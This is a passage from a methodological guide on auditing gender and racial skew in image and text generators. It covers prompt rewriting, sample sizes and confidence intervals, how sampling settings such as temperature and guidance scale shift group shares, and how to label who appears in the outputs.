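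Several images from one request may not be independent samples. ChatGPT Images 2.0 can produce up to eight consistent images from a single prompt, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*. If all eight images show the same character, they count as one draw.

The user's account can also affect the results. When Hammad and Sowah (2025) generated images through WhatsApp for *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, they observed that Meta's image model Emu drew on information about the user. An audit from a personal account may therefore measure what the product shows to that person. Auditors should use accounts with no history and switch off any memory or personalisation.

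### Products that rewrite the prompt

Many products change the prompt before generating an output. An older OpenAI developer page, *Image generation*, explains that the chat model automatically revises the user's prompt when it calls the image tool. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a similar step, on by default, for several versions of the image model Imagen. Microsoft says its cloud customers cannot turn this step off for OpenAI's older model DALL-E 3, and that one prompt can lead to many variants.

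In an example from Google Cloud's documentation, a user asks for an oil painting of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat. One rewrite of the prompt adds "a finely tailored tuxedo" and the other adds "a dapper suit", both with a bow tie. The top hat already suggests men's clothing, but in a prompt about a person, these additions would be strong cues for a man.

The share that users see is therefore an average over rewrites. If q(r | x) is the probability that the product turns prompt x into rewrite r, and p(g | r) is the probability that the image model then depicts group g, then

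p(g | x) = Σ q(r | x) · p(g | r)

where the sum runs over all possible rewrites. Imagine an image model that always draws a man for "an engineer" but draws a woman whenever the prompt asks for one. If the rewriter inserts "woman" into half of all prompts, the product shows 50% women. An audit of the product would find an even split, while an audit of the bare model would find only men. Neither result is wrong, but neither can replace the other.

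In Hammad and Sowah's audit, DALL-E 3 favoured women, unlike the two versions of Stable Diffusion they tested. They suggest that this may be because OpenAI changed the prompts, which they noticed during the experiment. If so, at least part of the skew came from the prompt rewriter rather than the image model.

Developers can also adjust a product in ways that don't show up in a rewritten prompt. In February 2024, Google paused the generation of people in its Gemini app after complaints about inaccurate images (Raghavan, 2024, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*). These included pictures of Black Nazi soldiers. Google explained that its tuning to make Gemini show "a range of people" had failed to account for some cases (quoted in Gizmodo, 2024). An audit that used only occupation prompts could have given that version of Gemini a good score and missed this failure.

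Newer products add further steps between the user's prompt and the image. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a thinking mode that reasons about a basic prompt and can search the web before it generates the image. The same prompt may therefore produce images of different people depending on the mode, and perhaps on what the search returns that day.

Where possible, an auditor should test the model and the product separately, and save the rewritten prompts. Counting how many of those prompts name a gender shows how much of the gender share in the product's images comes from the rewriter. OpenAI returns the revised prompt with each image. Google Cloud returns it only if the original prompt is under 30 words, but lets developers switch the rewriter off, with a warning that image quality may suffer. If auditors can't bypass a company's rewriter, their results describe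 the product on the test dates and provide little information about the underlying model.

### How many outputs to draw

Suppose that a model depicts women with probability p, and an auditor draws n independent outputs. The observed share will vary from one audit to the next, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

In about 95% of audits, the measured share will be within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, a distance called the margin of error. The margin is widest when the true share is 50%. In that case, 100 outputs give a standard error of 5 percentage points and a margin of error of 9.8 points.

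The formula can also be solved for the number of outputs needed to reach a desired margin. At p = 0.5, this number is 0.96 divided by the square of the margin, so a margin of 10 points requires about 100 outputs and a margin of 3 points requires about 1,070, or eleven times as many.

Comparing two shares takes more outputs than estimating one, because both are uncertain. In Vandewiele and colleagues' study, Stable Diffusion XL produced 82 male paramedics in 100 images without the word "corporate" in the prompt and 72 with it. The margin of error on that difference is about 12 points, so the drop could be chance. HiDream-I1-dev's drop from 72 male hospital directors to 25 has about the same margin of error and is too large to be chance.

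Researchers commonly generate ten images per prompt, which is enough only for rough conclusions. If seven of the ten images show men, the model's true share of men could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. Even if all ten show men, the model could plausibly still produce images of women a quarter of the time.

The simple margin is unreliable when a share is close to 0 or 1. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced two women among 100 surgeons, and the formula gives an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%, although a share cannot be negative. If the model had produced no women, the formula would give a margin of zero, as if none could ever appear.

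The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It includes every true share that would make the observed count unsurprising, and calculates the standard error from that true share instead of the observed one. If p̂ is the observed share and z is 1.96, the interval runs from

(p̂ + z²/2n − z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

to the same expression with a plus sign before the square root. For two women in 100 it goes from 0.6% to 7.0%. Auditors of generative models should use it by default, since so many of their counts are close to 0 or 100.

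When a group doesn't appear in any of n outputs, the 95% upper limit on its share is roughly 3/n, or 3% for 0 in 100. (The Wilson interval reaches 3.7% because it allows for error in both directions.) Vandewiele and colleagues generated five sets of 100 nurses with each model and found no men in any set. Across all five sets, the upper limit on a model's average share of male nurses is about 0.6%.

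### Outputs that share a template or a seed

All of these figures assume independent outputs. Auditors often break that assumption by writing a few templates and drawing many outputs from each. If "a photo of an engineer at work" favours men more than other wordings do, all twenty images drawn from that template are affected by the same bias, and the later images add little information to the first few.

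Statisticians measure this with the within-template correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two outputs from the same template are no more alike than two outputs from different templates. It is 1 if each template gives the same gender every time but the templates disagree with one another. With m outputs per template, the variance of the overall share grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

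If a study generates 20 images from each of five templates, and images from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The effective sample size is then 100 / 2.9, or about 34, which raises the margin of error from 9.8 to 16.7 percentage points.

More images from the same templates hardly help, as the following table shows for a correlation of 0.1 and a true share of 50%.

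| Templates | Images per template | Total images | Effective sample | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 34 | 16.7 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 71 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 48 | 14.2 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 345 | 5.3 |

A hundred images from a hundred templates give a larger effective sample than a thousand images from five. With five templates and this correlation, the effective sample cannot exceed 50, however many images are generated. Money for a larger audit should therefore go to new templates first.

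Real correlations can be much higher than 0.1. FLUX.1-dev's portraits of surgeons included 17, 17, 7, 67 and 5 men under the five adjectives, which gives an estimated correlation of about 0.34. At that value, the 500 portraits provide as much information about wordings in general as 15 independent ones. This case is extreme because Vandewiele and colleagues chose the adjectives to see whether they would shift the gender balance. Ordinary paraphrases should differ less.

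The design effect matters only if the auditor wants to generalise beyond the templates. If the claim is that FLUX.1-dev produces 17 men when asked for a plain portrait of a surgeon, 100 images of that exact prompt are 100 independent draws. The broader claim that FLUX.1-dev depicts surgeons as women also depends on the choice of templates, which are a small sample of the ways to ask for a picture of a surgeon.

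Random seeds create a similar link between outputs. An image generator's seed is the number that sets its starting noise. On a model that the auditor runs locally, repeating the same prompt, seed and settings normally produces the same picture, which adds no new information. Different prompts with the same seed start from the same noise, so their pictures can share features.

Dai and colleagues used the same three seeds for all 1,831 scenes in their benchmark. Reusing seeds helps when comparing two versions of a prompt, because some of the randomness affects both and cancels out. It is less suitable for estimating an overall rate. According to one of their scoring models, 67.7% to 73.6% of the neutral images leaned towards the stereotype, depending on the seed, although under two other scoring methods the rates for the three seeds were within about two points of each other. An auditor who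 only needs the overall rate should use a new seed for every image.

In their data, scores for the same prompts under two seeds had a correlation of 0.62, so a prompt that leaned one way in one image often leaned less, or not at all, in the next. The researchers estimated that averaging the scores from three images raised the reliability to 0.83, where 1 would mean a score free of random noise.

An auditor can use a cluster bootstrap to get a valid confidence interval without knowing the correlation in advance. Dai and colleagues drew 1,831 scenes at random from their list, allowing a scene to appear more than once or not at all, and kept all images of each chosen scene together. They repeated this 1,000 times and used the spread of the results to calculate the interval. The method works well with thousands of scenes, but five templates are too few.

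### Testing many occupations at once

A test at the usual 5% level gives a false positive one time in 20 when there is no skew. An audit of 20 occupations with no skew would have a 64% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95^20). Girrbach and colleagues' 3,217 prompts and five models would allow 16,085 separate tests, and about 800 of them would be false positives if there were no skew.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real skews. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the positive results. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 2 × 0.05/m, and so on. The largest p-value that falls below its threshold counts as positive, as do all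 the smaller ones.

In *T2IAT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran eight tests based on a psychological test of unconscious associations on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated images from a neutral prompt and from versions with added words such as "male" or "female", then measured which of the altered sets the neutral images resembled more. To get a p-value, they shuffled the images between the two concepts 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled data gave a larger difference.

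Four of the eight p-values were below 0.05. Two were below 0.001, including the one for careers and family with men and women. The p-value was 0.003 for straight and gay people and 0.019 for light and dark skin. The Bonferroni threshold for eight tests is 0.00625, so the skin-tone result is not significant under that correction. It is significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, where the fourth-smallest p-value must be below 0.025. The skin-tone result was also the surprising one, because the images associated dark skin, not light skin, with pleasantness. The test should be repeated with new images before anyone relies on that result.

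Benjamini–Hochberg is usually the better choice for an audit that screens hundreds of occupations, because a few false alarms do little harm if the auditor follows them up. *Exposing Blindspots* used it to test whether images for different countries looked traditional or modern. A company accused of one particular stereotype can fairly ask for the stricter standard.

Neither correction helps if the auditor selects the prompts with the most stereotyped images and then reports results from those same images. Some of those prompts scored high by chance, and their scores will fall when new images are generated. Dai and colleagues kept only the 1,831 of 4,705 scenes that had leaned towards a stereotype on Qwen-Image, so although 52% of the neutral images in their benchmark showed the stereotype, that figure is not an estimate for scenes in general. To check the selection, they generated new images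 for 300 kept scenes and 300 rejected ones. The average lean of the kept scenes fell from 1.73 to 1.20, but much of it was real. In the new images, 61% of the kept scenes leaned towards the stereotype, compared with 9% of the rejected ones.

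## How temperature and other settings change the result

An auditor has to choose the sampling settings as well as the prompts. Changing these settings can turn a mild skew into one where every output depicts the same group, even with the same model and prompt.

### The arithmetic of temperature and top-p

A language model calculates a score z for every possible next token. At temperature T, the probability of a token is proportional to e^(z/T). For any two tokens, such as "he" and "she", it follows that

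odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40%, which makes the odds 1.5 to 1. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the odds become 2.25 to 1 and the split becomes 69/31. At T = 1.5 the exponent is 2/3 and the split is 57/43. The formula is undefined at T = 0, where the software takes the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

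| Split at T = 1 | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 100/0 | 69/31 | 64/36 | 57/43 |
| 80/20 | 100/0 | 94/6 | 88/12 | 72/28 |
| 95/5 | 100/0 | 99.7/0.3 | 98.5/1.5 | 88/12 |

At T = 0, an auditor can't tell these three models apart. Higher temperatures bring the splits closer to even, but slowly. Turning a 95/5 split into 60/40 would take a temperature of about 7.3, and most models start writing nonsense at temperatures far below that.

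Top-p sampling can remove a group from the outputs completely. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability reaches p, and discards the rest. If "he" has a probability of 95% and "she" has 5%, a top-p of 0.9 keeps only "he", and the split becomes 100/0. A 60/40 split does not change, because neither word reaches 90% alone.

The two settings also combine. Software commonly applies the temperature first, and T = 0.5 turns any split more lopsided than 75/25 into one more lopsided than 90/10, so a top-p of 0.9 then removes the less likely word. For example, a model with an 80/20 split between "he" and "she" would never write "she". In real sentences the model chooses among more words than these two, so the exact cut-off varies, but top-p never removes the more likely pronoun while keeping the less likely one.

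### Gender that an earlier word has settled

Temperature acts on one token at a time, and an earlier word may settle a character's gender before the story reaches its first pronoun. After "David inspected the bridge before", the next pronoun will be "he" at almost any usable temperature. Temperature matters more when the model picks the name.

Lowering the temperature can reverse a gender skew because it favours the most likely name, not the most likely gender. Suppose that at T = 1 a model names an engineer David 30% of the time and uses each of seven women's names 10% of the time, so 70% of the engineers are women. At T = 0.5 the share of women falls to 44%, and at T = 0 every engineer is David.

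Averages over many occupations can hide such changes. If the share of women goes from 70% to 100% in one occupation and from 30% to zero in another, the average stays at 50%. In *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026), the language model Qwen2.5-7B wrote stories from 180 prompts about people in 60 occupations. Women were 78.6% of the protagonists at T = 1 and 81.7% under greedy decoding. The overall share hardly moved, but greedy decoding always produces the same story from the same prompt, so the share for each prompt must have gone to 0% or 100%.

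### Mixed evidence on temperature and bias

Recent studies have mostly found that temperature has little effect on bias, but several measured something other than which demographic groups appear in the outputs. In *SESGO*, Robles, Bernal and colleagues (2025) gave six chat models multiple-choice questions in Spanish about stereotypes common in Latin America. Some questions left out the information needed to answer them, so the correct choice was "unknown". The bias score combined the error rate with a measure of which group the errors disfavoured, and a perfect model would score zero.

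On these ambiguous questions, the scores of five models moved by less than 0.04 between T = 0.1 and T = 1.0. GPT-4o mini, for example, stayed between 0.196 and 0.199. The sixth model, a small version of DeepSeek R1, jumped between about −0.1 and +0.1, but much of this movement comes from the scoring formula, which makes the whole score positive or negative depending on which group the errors disfavour. DeepSeek's errors were almost evenly divided, so a change of half a percentage point was enough to flip the sign.

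This stability is consistent with the arithmetic above, because the scores are averages over many questions and opposite changes can cancel out. The tests also stopped at T = 1.0, and only higher temperatures would have made the answers more varied than the models' original probabilities would produce.

*DIF* (Yin and Huang, 2025) tested whether models got worse at school maths when told to answer as, for instance, "a helpful Asian American assistant". A score of 100 would mean that identity made no difference. One small Llama model scored 77 at a temperature of 0.2, 54 at 0.6 and 58 at 1.0, while a much larger one stayed between 89 and 93. The results were noisy, with no clear pattern across the eight models. Because the study measured accuracy under an assigned identity, it is weak evidence about whom a model depicts when the prompt leaves identity open.

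An older paper, *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (Akyürek, Kocyigit et al., 2022), seems to point the other way. GPT-2 completed sentences about men and women, and a classifier rated how toxic the text was. With ten new tokens per completion, the text about women was about 7% more toxic at T = 1.0, but the text about men was more toxic at T = 0.6.

A 7% gap is easy to reverse, though, and other choices mattered as much. Generating 50 tokens instead of ten raised the gap from 7% to 43%. When Akyürek and colleagues tested GPT-3 with the same set of prompts, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 changed the toxicity ratio between the groups from 1.83 to 1.60 under one classifier and from 0.85 to 0.84 under another. At both temperatures, the classifiers disagreed about which group got the more toxic text. The GPT-2 results are therefore a good reason to report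 settings, but they are not evidence that temperature reverses stereotypes in today's models.

### Narrowing by post-training

Raising the temperature can do little to balance a model's outputs when its probabilities are already extreme. If post-training has turned a 60/40 split into 95/5, sampling at T = 1.5 only brings it back to 88/12.

The evidence for such narrowing mostly concerns opinions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies that found less variety in models' survey answers than in people's, particularly after instruction tuning, a part of post-training. In their own experiment, Williams, Weeber and colleagues asked Phi-3-mini, a small instruction-tuned model, 193 questions from the World Values Survey, 500 times each. At T = 0.9, the model never varied its answer to ten of the questions.

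The researchers also told the model to answer as a member of a group, such as Germans or conservatives. They measured the spread of its answers on a scale from 0, where all answers are identical, to a maximum of 0.25. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased the spread from 0.068 to 0.078. This brought the model's answers closer to those of real respondents, but the model's answers still varied too little. Higher temperatures also produced more invalid answers.

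Further training widened the spread of answers more than temperature did. Versions of the model that other researchers had trained on Reddit posts from each group had a spread of 0.104 at T = 0.6, which is 0.036 more than the version with only a written instruction. The whole temperature range added just 0.010. Williams and colleagues did not test the model before instruction tuning, so their results show that training can widen the answers but not that post-training had narrowed them. Survey answers also cannot establish whether the characters in a model's stories have become more uniform.

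### When the model sees its earlier answers

Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of how temperature affects repeated outputs in *B-score*. They sent GPT-4o the same request 1,000 times at each of three temperatures, with a new conversation every time. When asked for a random digit, the model answered 7 every time at T = 0 and still about 40% of the time at T = 1.5, compared with 10% for a fair choice. When told to choose randomly between Trump and Biden, it favoured Biden at all three temperatures.

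At GPT-4o's default temperature of 0.7, the model picked 7 about 70% of the time. If four other digits shared the remaining 30% equally, the formula predicts that the share of 7s would fall to about 41% at a temperature of 1.5, close to the observed 40%.

Repeating the question within one conversation had a much larger effect. Vo and colleagues asked each question 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times in a single conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers. On random-choice questions with four options, GPT-4o's most common answer fell from 77% of responses in separate conversations to 29% in a single one, close to the 25% expected from a fair choice. On opinion questions, it fell only from 89% to 68%.

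Their name for the difference between the two frequencies is the B-score:

B-score(a) = P_single(a) − P_multi(a)

The score for the digit 7 is about 0.6, because the model chose 7 in 70% of separate conversations but only about 10% of the time within a single conversation. A score near zero means that seeing earlier answers made little or no difference, either because the model did not choose any one answer more often than the others or because it kept choosing the same one.

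The researchers also tried questions from BBQ, a widely used benchmark of social bias, after removing the option "unknown". Each question then offered two people from different groups, without enough information to choose between them. On average across four models, the more frequent answer made up 94% of responses in separate conversations and 77% within a single conversation.

Vo and colleagues conclude that testing a model in separate conversations may overestimate its bias, but this depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks for ten engineers in one chat may get a more balanced set than an audit of separate requests would suggest. But when ten people each ask for one engineer, the model cannot balance its answers against one another. Auditors interested in long chats should therefore test them as an additional condition.

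### Diffusion language models

Most language models generate text from left to right. At T = 1 with top-p switched off, their outputs are exact draws from the model's probabilities. Diffusion language models start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily in order. The software chooses which token goes into each position and when to make it final. Che and colleagues found that this timing changes who appears in the text.

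Their main example is LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Each step of its default procedure works like this:

1. The model calculates probabilities for every blank position and draws a token for each.
2. The software scores each drawn token by the probability the model gave it.
3. The software keeps the highest-scoring tokens and discards the others. The model draws again for those positions in the next step.

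This procedure for keeping tokens, called the commit rule, works against the less likely gender. Suppose "he" has a probability of 60% at a position and "she" 40%. The model will draw "she" 40% of the time, but a drawn "she" gets a lower score than a drawn "he", so the software discards it more often. The model then draws again for that position, and "he" is likely to have the higher probability again. In one actual step, the position where the model had drawn "She" ranked 25th out of 28. It would have ranked third if the rule had scored each position by its most likely token instead of the drawn one.

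Che and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a commit rule like LLaDA's multiplies the odds of the more likely option by at least one. They estimated this factor at 2.3 for LLaDA, which would cut the less likely option's probability from 40% to 22%. For Dream, another open diffusion model, the factor was about 50 with the same kind of rule.

To separate the software's effect from the model's own skew, the researchers estimated how likely the model itself was to write about a woman. They ran the network once with every position blank to get the probability of each token at each position. They then took the early position where a gendered pronoun was most likely and calculated what share of the pronoun probability there went to female pronouns.

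The conventional alternative is to generate many stories. A sample of 120 stories, each written in 96 steps, takes 11,520 passes for a single prompt. The researchers did this for 60 prompts, using T = 1 and one token per step so that the software would add no bias. The one-pass estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the sampled results for LLaDA. The average error was about five percentage points, and sampling noise alone would have produced about three.

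For a story about a manager, the one-pass reading gave a 66% probability of a woman. Under the default commit rule, only 21% of LLaDA's stories about managers had a female protagonist. To describe all 60 occupations, Che and colleagues fitted the equation

logit(s) = α + β·logit(b)

where b is the model's own probability of a woman, s is the share of women in the stories, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. If the stories followed the model's probabilities, β would be 1 and α would be 0. The slope β was 1.80, so occupations that leaned towards either gender leaned further in the stories. The intercept α was −0.79, which means an additional shift towards men in every occupation.

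The manager is an extreme case compared with the average pattern. A slope of 1.80 alone would have raised the share of women from 66% to 77%, because it increases the lead of whichever gender is already ahead. The shift towards men would then have lowered the share to 60%, but the actual share was 21%.

Much of the shift towards men seems to come from the order in which the software fills the positions. When it starts with the positions the model is most certain about, the story acquires male-leaning context before its first pronoun. The researchers tested this on prompts for which LLaDA's probabilities were close to even. They stopped stories just before the first gendered word and let the software finish them in random order. The protagonist was a man in 69% of stories whose first part was filled in most-certain-first order, compared with 49% of those whose first part was filled in random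 order. Under the default rule, speeding up generation by keeping four tokens per step instead of one raised the share of men from 55% to 80%.

Raising the temperature does not fix this, because the commit rule keeps discarding the additional unlikely tokens that the model draws. The table below gives LLaDA's slopes with top-p switched off. The alternative rule does not depend on which token the model has drawn. Another language model rated the fluency of the resulting stories from 1 to 5.

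| Temperature | Slope, default rule | Slope, alternative rule | Fluency, alternative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.00 | 1.81 | 3.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.44 | 3.16 |
| 0.7 | 1.78 | 1.16 | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.73 | 0.76 | 1.72 |
| 1.3 | 1.43 | 0.57 | 1.01 |

At T = 0.5 the two rules give fairly similar results, so the low temperature itself probably causes much of the exaggeration there. The commit rule matters more at higher temperatures, where it keeps the slope well above 1. Under the alternative rule, the slope reaches 1 somewhere between T = 0.7 and T = 1.0, but the text degrades badly. At T = 1.0, 87% of the English stories contained Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters.

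The researchers' remedy is to choose the protagonist's pronoun first, in whatever proportions the auditor or developer wants, and then let the model write the story around it. When the target was equal shares, the results came within 1.4 percentage points of it on both LLaDA and Dream, and the stories became more fluent. Both the remedy and the one-pass reading depend on single tokens such as "she", so neither covers names, and the experiments did not test race or age.

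### Guidance scale in image generators

The guidance scale does to images roughly what a low temperature does to text. At each step from noise to picture, the model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅. The software then combines the two predictions:

prediction = ε(∅) + w·(ε(c) − ε(∅))

Here w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the result is simply the prediction for the prompt, and higher values push the picture further towards whatever distinguishes the prompt from no prompt. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, give the distribution that this procedure aims for as

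p(x)·p(c | x)^w

where p(x) is the probability of image x without a prompt and p(c | x) is how well the prompt fits the image. The scale is an exponent, as 1/T is for text.

A hypothetical image model draws men and women equally often without a prompt, but "engineer" fits a picture of a man twice as well as a picture of a woman. At a guidance scale of w = 1, two thirds of its engineers are men. The share rises to 89% at w = 3 and 97% at w = 5. Real generators only approximate this pattern, but the example shows how stronger guidance can turn a moderate association into output where the same group appears nearly every time.

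Kim and colleagues split the total skew into model bias, which exists at a reference scale, and guidance bias, which appears when the scale changes. With equal shares as the reference distribution, the imaginary model has 17 percentage points of model bias at w = 1 and another 30 points of guidance bias at w = 5. They also prove that the intended distribution keeps the same group shares at every scale if the prompt fits images of all groups equally well.

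In one set of experiments, the skew of FLUX.2, a recent image generator, grew with the guidance scale. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had retrained to give balanced outputs also became less balanced when the scale changed. A developer who balances a model at one scale therefore can't assume it will stay balanced when users choose another.

Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set out a way to test this. The auditor fixes a list of K scales in advance, generates N images at each from the same N sets of starting noise, and reports the largest gap from the reference distribution. With 95% confidence, the true largest gap is within

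√(ln(2K/0.05)/(2N))

of the measured one. For five scales and 100 images at each, this margin is 16 percentage points, and for 1,000 images at each it is about five. Suppose that the auditor tolerates a gap of ten points and measures a worst gap of 20. With 100 images per scale the true gap could be anywhere from 4 to 36 points, so the audit is inconclusive. With 1,000 it is at least 15, which counts as a violation.

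Fixing the scales in advance stops the auditor from picking the most or least flattering one afterwards. The formula accounts for checking all K scales and makes few assumptions, so its margins are wider than those of an ordinary confidence interval. Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model to predict the shares at different scales, because generating thousands of images per prompt is expensive.

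### Steps, seeds and distilled models

There is less evidence on the other image settings. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports that the way a diffusion model samples its images can strengthen or weaken bias, and includes experiments that vary the number of steps. Which way bias will shift is hard to predict for an untested model, so an auditor should run the audit at the default number of steps and check at least one other value.

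Distilled models need a separate audit. Distillation trains a fast student model to produce in a few steps what its teacher produces in many. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) reports that these students often turn different starting noise into similar pictures. (The "bias" in the title is a numerical correction, not a social bias.) Replacing a student's first step with the teacher's, while leaving its other three steps unchanged, restored most of the variety.

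These studies of distilled image models measured variety in general and did not count demographic groups. A distilled model could lose variety in poses and backgrounds while keeping the gender shares of the model it was trained to imitate. It could also produce mostly one kind of person, in which case using new seeds would add few others. Results for a full model such as FLUX.1-dev should not stand in for results for a four-step version.

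### Which settings to test and report

An audit should start with the deployed default settings, because they determine what most users see. However, defaults are a poor basis for comparing models because they vary. In the services that Vo and colleagues used, the default temperature was 0.3 for Command R, 0.6 for Llama 3.1, 0.7 for GPT-4o and 1.0 for Gemini 1.5. A model with a 60/40 split in favor of men would produce 79% men at T = 0.3 and 60% at T = 1.0, so two models with identical probabilities could appear to have very different skews. An audit that ranks ordinary language models should add a run at T = 1 with top-p switched off, which measures the models' own probabilities.

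The auditor then runs a sweep, changing one setting at a time. A subset of the prompts is usually enough. For text, T = 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 would cover these defaults fairly well, and testing a higher value can show whether a rare group reappears before the text becomes incoherent. Greedy decoding adds little because it gives only one output per prompt. For images, the sweep should cover the range of guidance scales that users can select and reuse the same seeds at each scale.

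Akyürek and colleagues recommend a table with a row for each combination of prompt set and decoding settings and a column for each measure. If the audit covers occupations, the table should also show results for each occupation separately. Audits of diffusion language models should also report the commit rule, the order in which the software fills positions, and the number of tokens it keeps per step. If a company hides its settings, the auditor can give only the product's name and version and the test dates, and should state that the settings are unknown.

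## Labelling who appears in the outputs

Before an auditor can count who appears in a set of outputs, a person or a program has to label each one. Labelling errors can be larger than the skew the auditor is trying to measure. In one test on generated portraits, a widely used face classifier missed so many women that it would have reported an evenly split set as 26% women.

### What a label describes

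A generated person has no identity of their own, so a label describes how they are perceived, such as whether viewers see the engineer in a picture as a man of about 40. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the gender labels on its 56,000 generated faces as a measure of how the models encode gender visually.

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) object in *Stable Bias* to labelling people in generated images by gender or ethnicity. They argue that both are matters of how people see themselves, so nobody can determine them from appearance, and that fixed categories do further damage when they pass from labelled datasets into new systems. The main argument for labelling is that viewers sort the people in pictures into these categories anyway. If nearly everyone who sees a hundred generated engineers takes them for men, that perception makes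 the set stereotypical.

If labels record how viewers perceive the people in the outputs, the standard for checking them is human viewers' judgments, and viewers in different countries may disagree. Comparisons with workforce statistics also become less exact, because those statistics usually record how workers describe themselves.

### Labelling images

**Face classifiers** find a face, crop the picture to it and assign it a category learned from labelled photographs. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on portraits from two versions of Stable Diffusion. The prompts named a race and a gender, and a label counted as correct if it matched the prompt. The last column shows what each classifier would report for a set that was half women.

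| Classifier and image model | Women labelled correctly | Men labelled correctly | Reported share of women in an even set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51.1% | 99.6% | 26% |
| DeepFace, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 76.5% | 100% | 38% |
| InsightFace, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 80.9% | 87.5% | 47% |
| InsightFace, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 83.0% | 89.8% | 47% |
| FairFace, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 96.8% | 98.9% | 49% |
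| FairFace, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 99.8% | 100% | 50% |

Some of these errors could have occurred because the image model drew a man when the prompt specified a woman. That can't explain much of DeepFace's result, because FairFace's labels matched the prompt for nearly all of the same pictures.

The errors also depend on the rest of the prompt. DeepFace correctly labelled 68.7% of "happy" women from Stable Diffusion 2.1 but only 11.3% of "unhappy" ones. An auditor who used DeepFace to compare happy and unhappy people would conclude that the model rarely draws unhappy women, even if it drew as many of them as happy women. Among women with no such adjective in the prompt, DeepFace did worst on Black women, labelling 32.5% correctly.

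FairFace is the safest of the three for gender, but it is weaker on race and age. On real photographs, Wei and colleagues measured an accuracy of 97% for gender, 90% for race and 73% for age, with most age errors falling in a neighbouring age group. FairFace was much less reliable for Latino and Indian faces, so the team merged these with Middle Eastern faces into a category called "Others". An audit with these categories can't show whether a model leaves out Indian people. The team's 19 human raters also often confused the three merged groups with one another, although they identified White, Black and Asian faces with 89% to 97% accuracy.

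Face classifiers also need a visible face. Wei and colleagues replaced every picture in which the software found no face. This happened most often for "fearful" people, because many covered their faces with their hands. Auditors should report how many pictures they lose this way and for which prompts.

**CLIP** is a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. To label gender, the auditor compares each picture with phrases such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman" and takes the closer match. This works for any category the auditor can put into words, but its accuracy varies. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) reports a comparison in which CLIP and FairFace both labelled gender perfectly, but CLIP labelled race poorly. CLIP also uses the whole picture, so a nurse's uniform could push the label towards "woman". Running it again on cropped faces shows whether clothing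 or background affects the result.

**Vision-language models** answer questions about a picture. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) used BLIP-2 to label the "perceived gender" of the person shown. Such a model can pick out the engineer in a group and answer that the gender is unclear. But it may also guess from the setting, and its answers can change with the wording of the question. It helps to ask in several ways and compare the answers with human labels, as *FairGen* (2025) did with crowd workers on 100 images.

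**Skin-tone scales** avoid racial categories. The Fitzpatrick scale has six skin types and originally described how skin reacts to sunlight, while the newer Monk scale has ten shades. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) mentions audits that set equal shares of six skin tones as the target. The measured tone changes with lighting and picture style, so a generator that often produces dimly lit rooms can appear to produce darker-skinned people more often than it does. Auditors can test for this by relighting the same face and labelling it again. Skin tone also can't stand in for race, because people of the same race can have very different skin tones.

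**Human raters** are the standard for checking the other methods, but they are slow and bring their own expectations. They should not see the prompt, since a word like "nurse" might sway them. Several people should label each picture independently, and the auditor should report how often they agree.

The auditor needs a separate error rate for each group, whatever the labelling method. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, one reviewer agreed with DeepFace on 48 of 50 images. The true rate of agreement could be from about 87% to 99%, and the auditor could not tell from the overall figure whether most of the errors involved women.

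When a picture shows several people, each person needs a label. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) found in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* that people in the same generated picture tend to resemble each other demographically. Four nurses in one picture therefore provide less information than four independent draws.

### Labelling text

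Unlike a picture, a story can state a character's gender outright. The difficulty is matching the stated gender to the right character, or noticing that the story doesn't state one.

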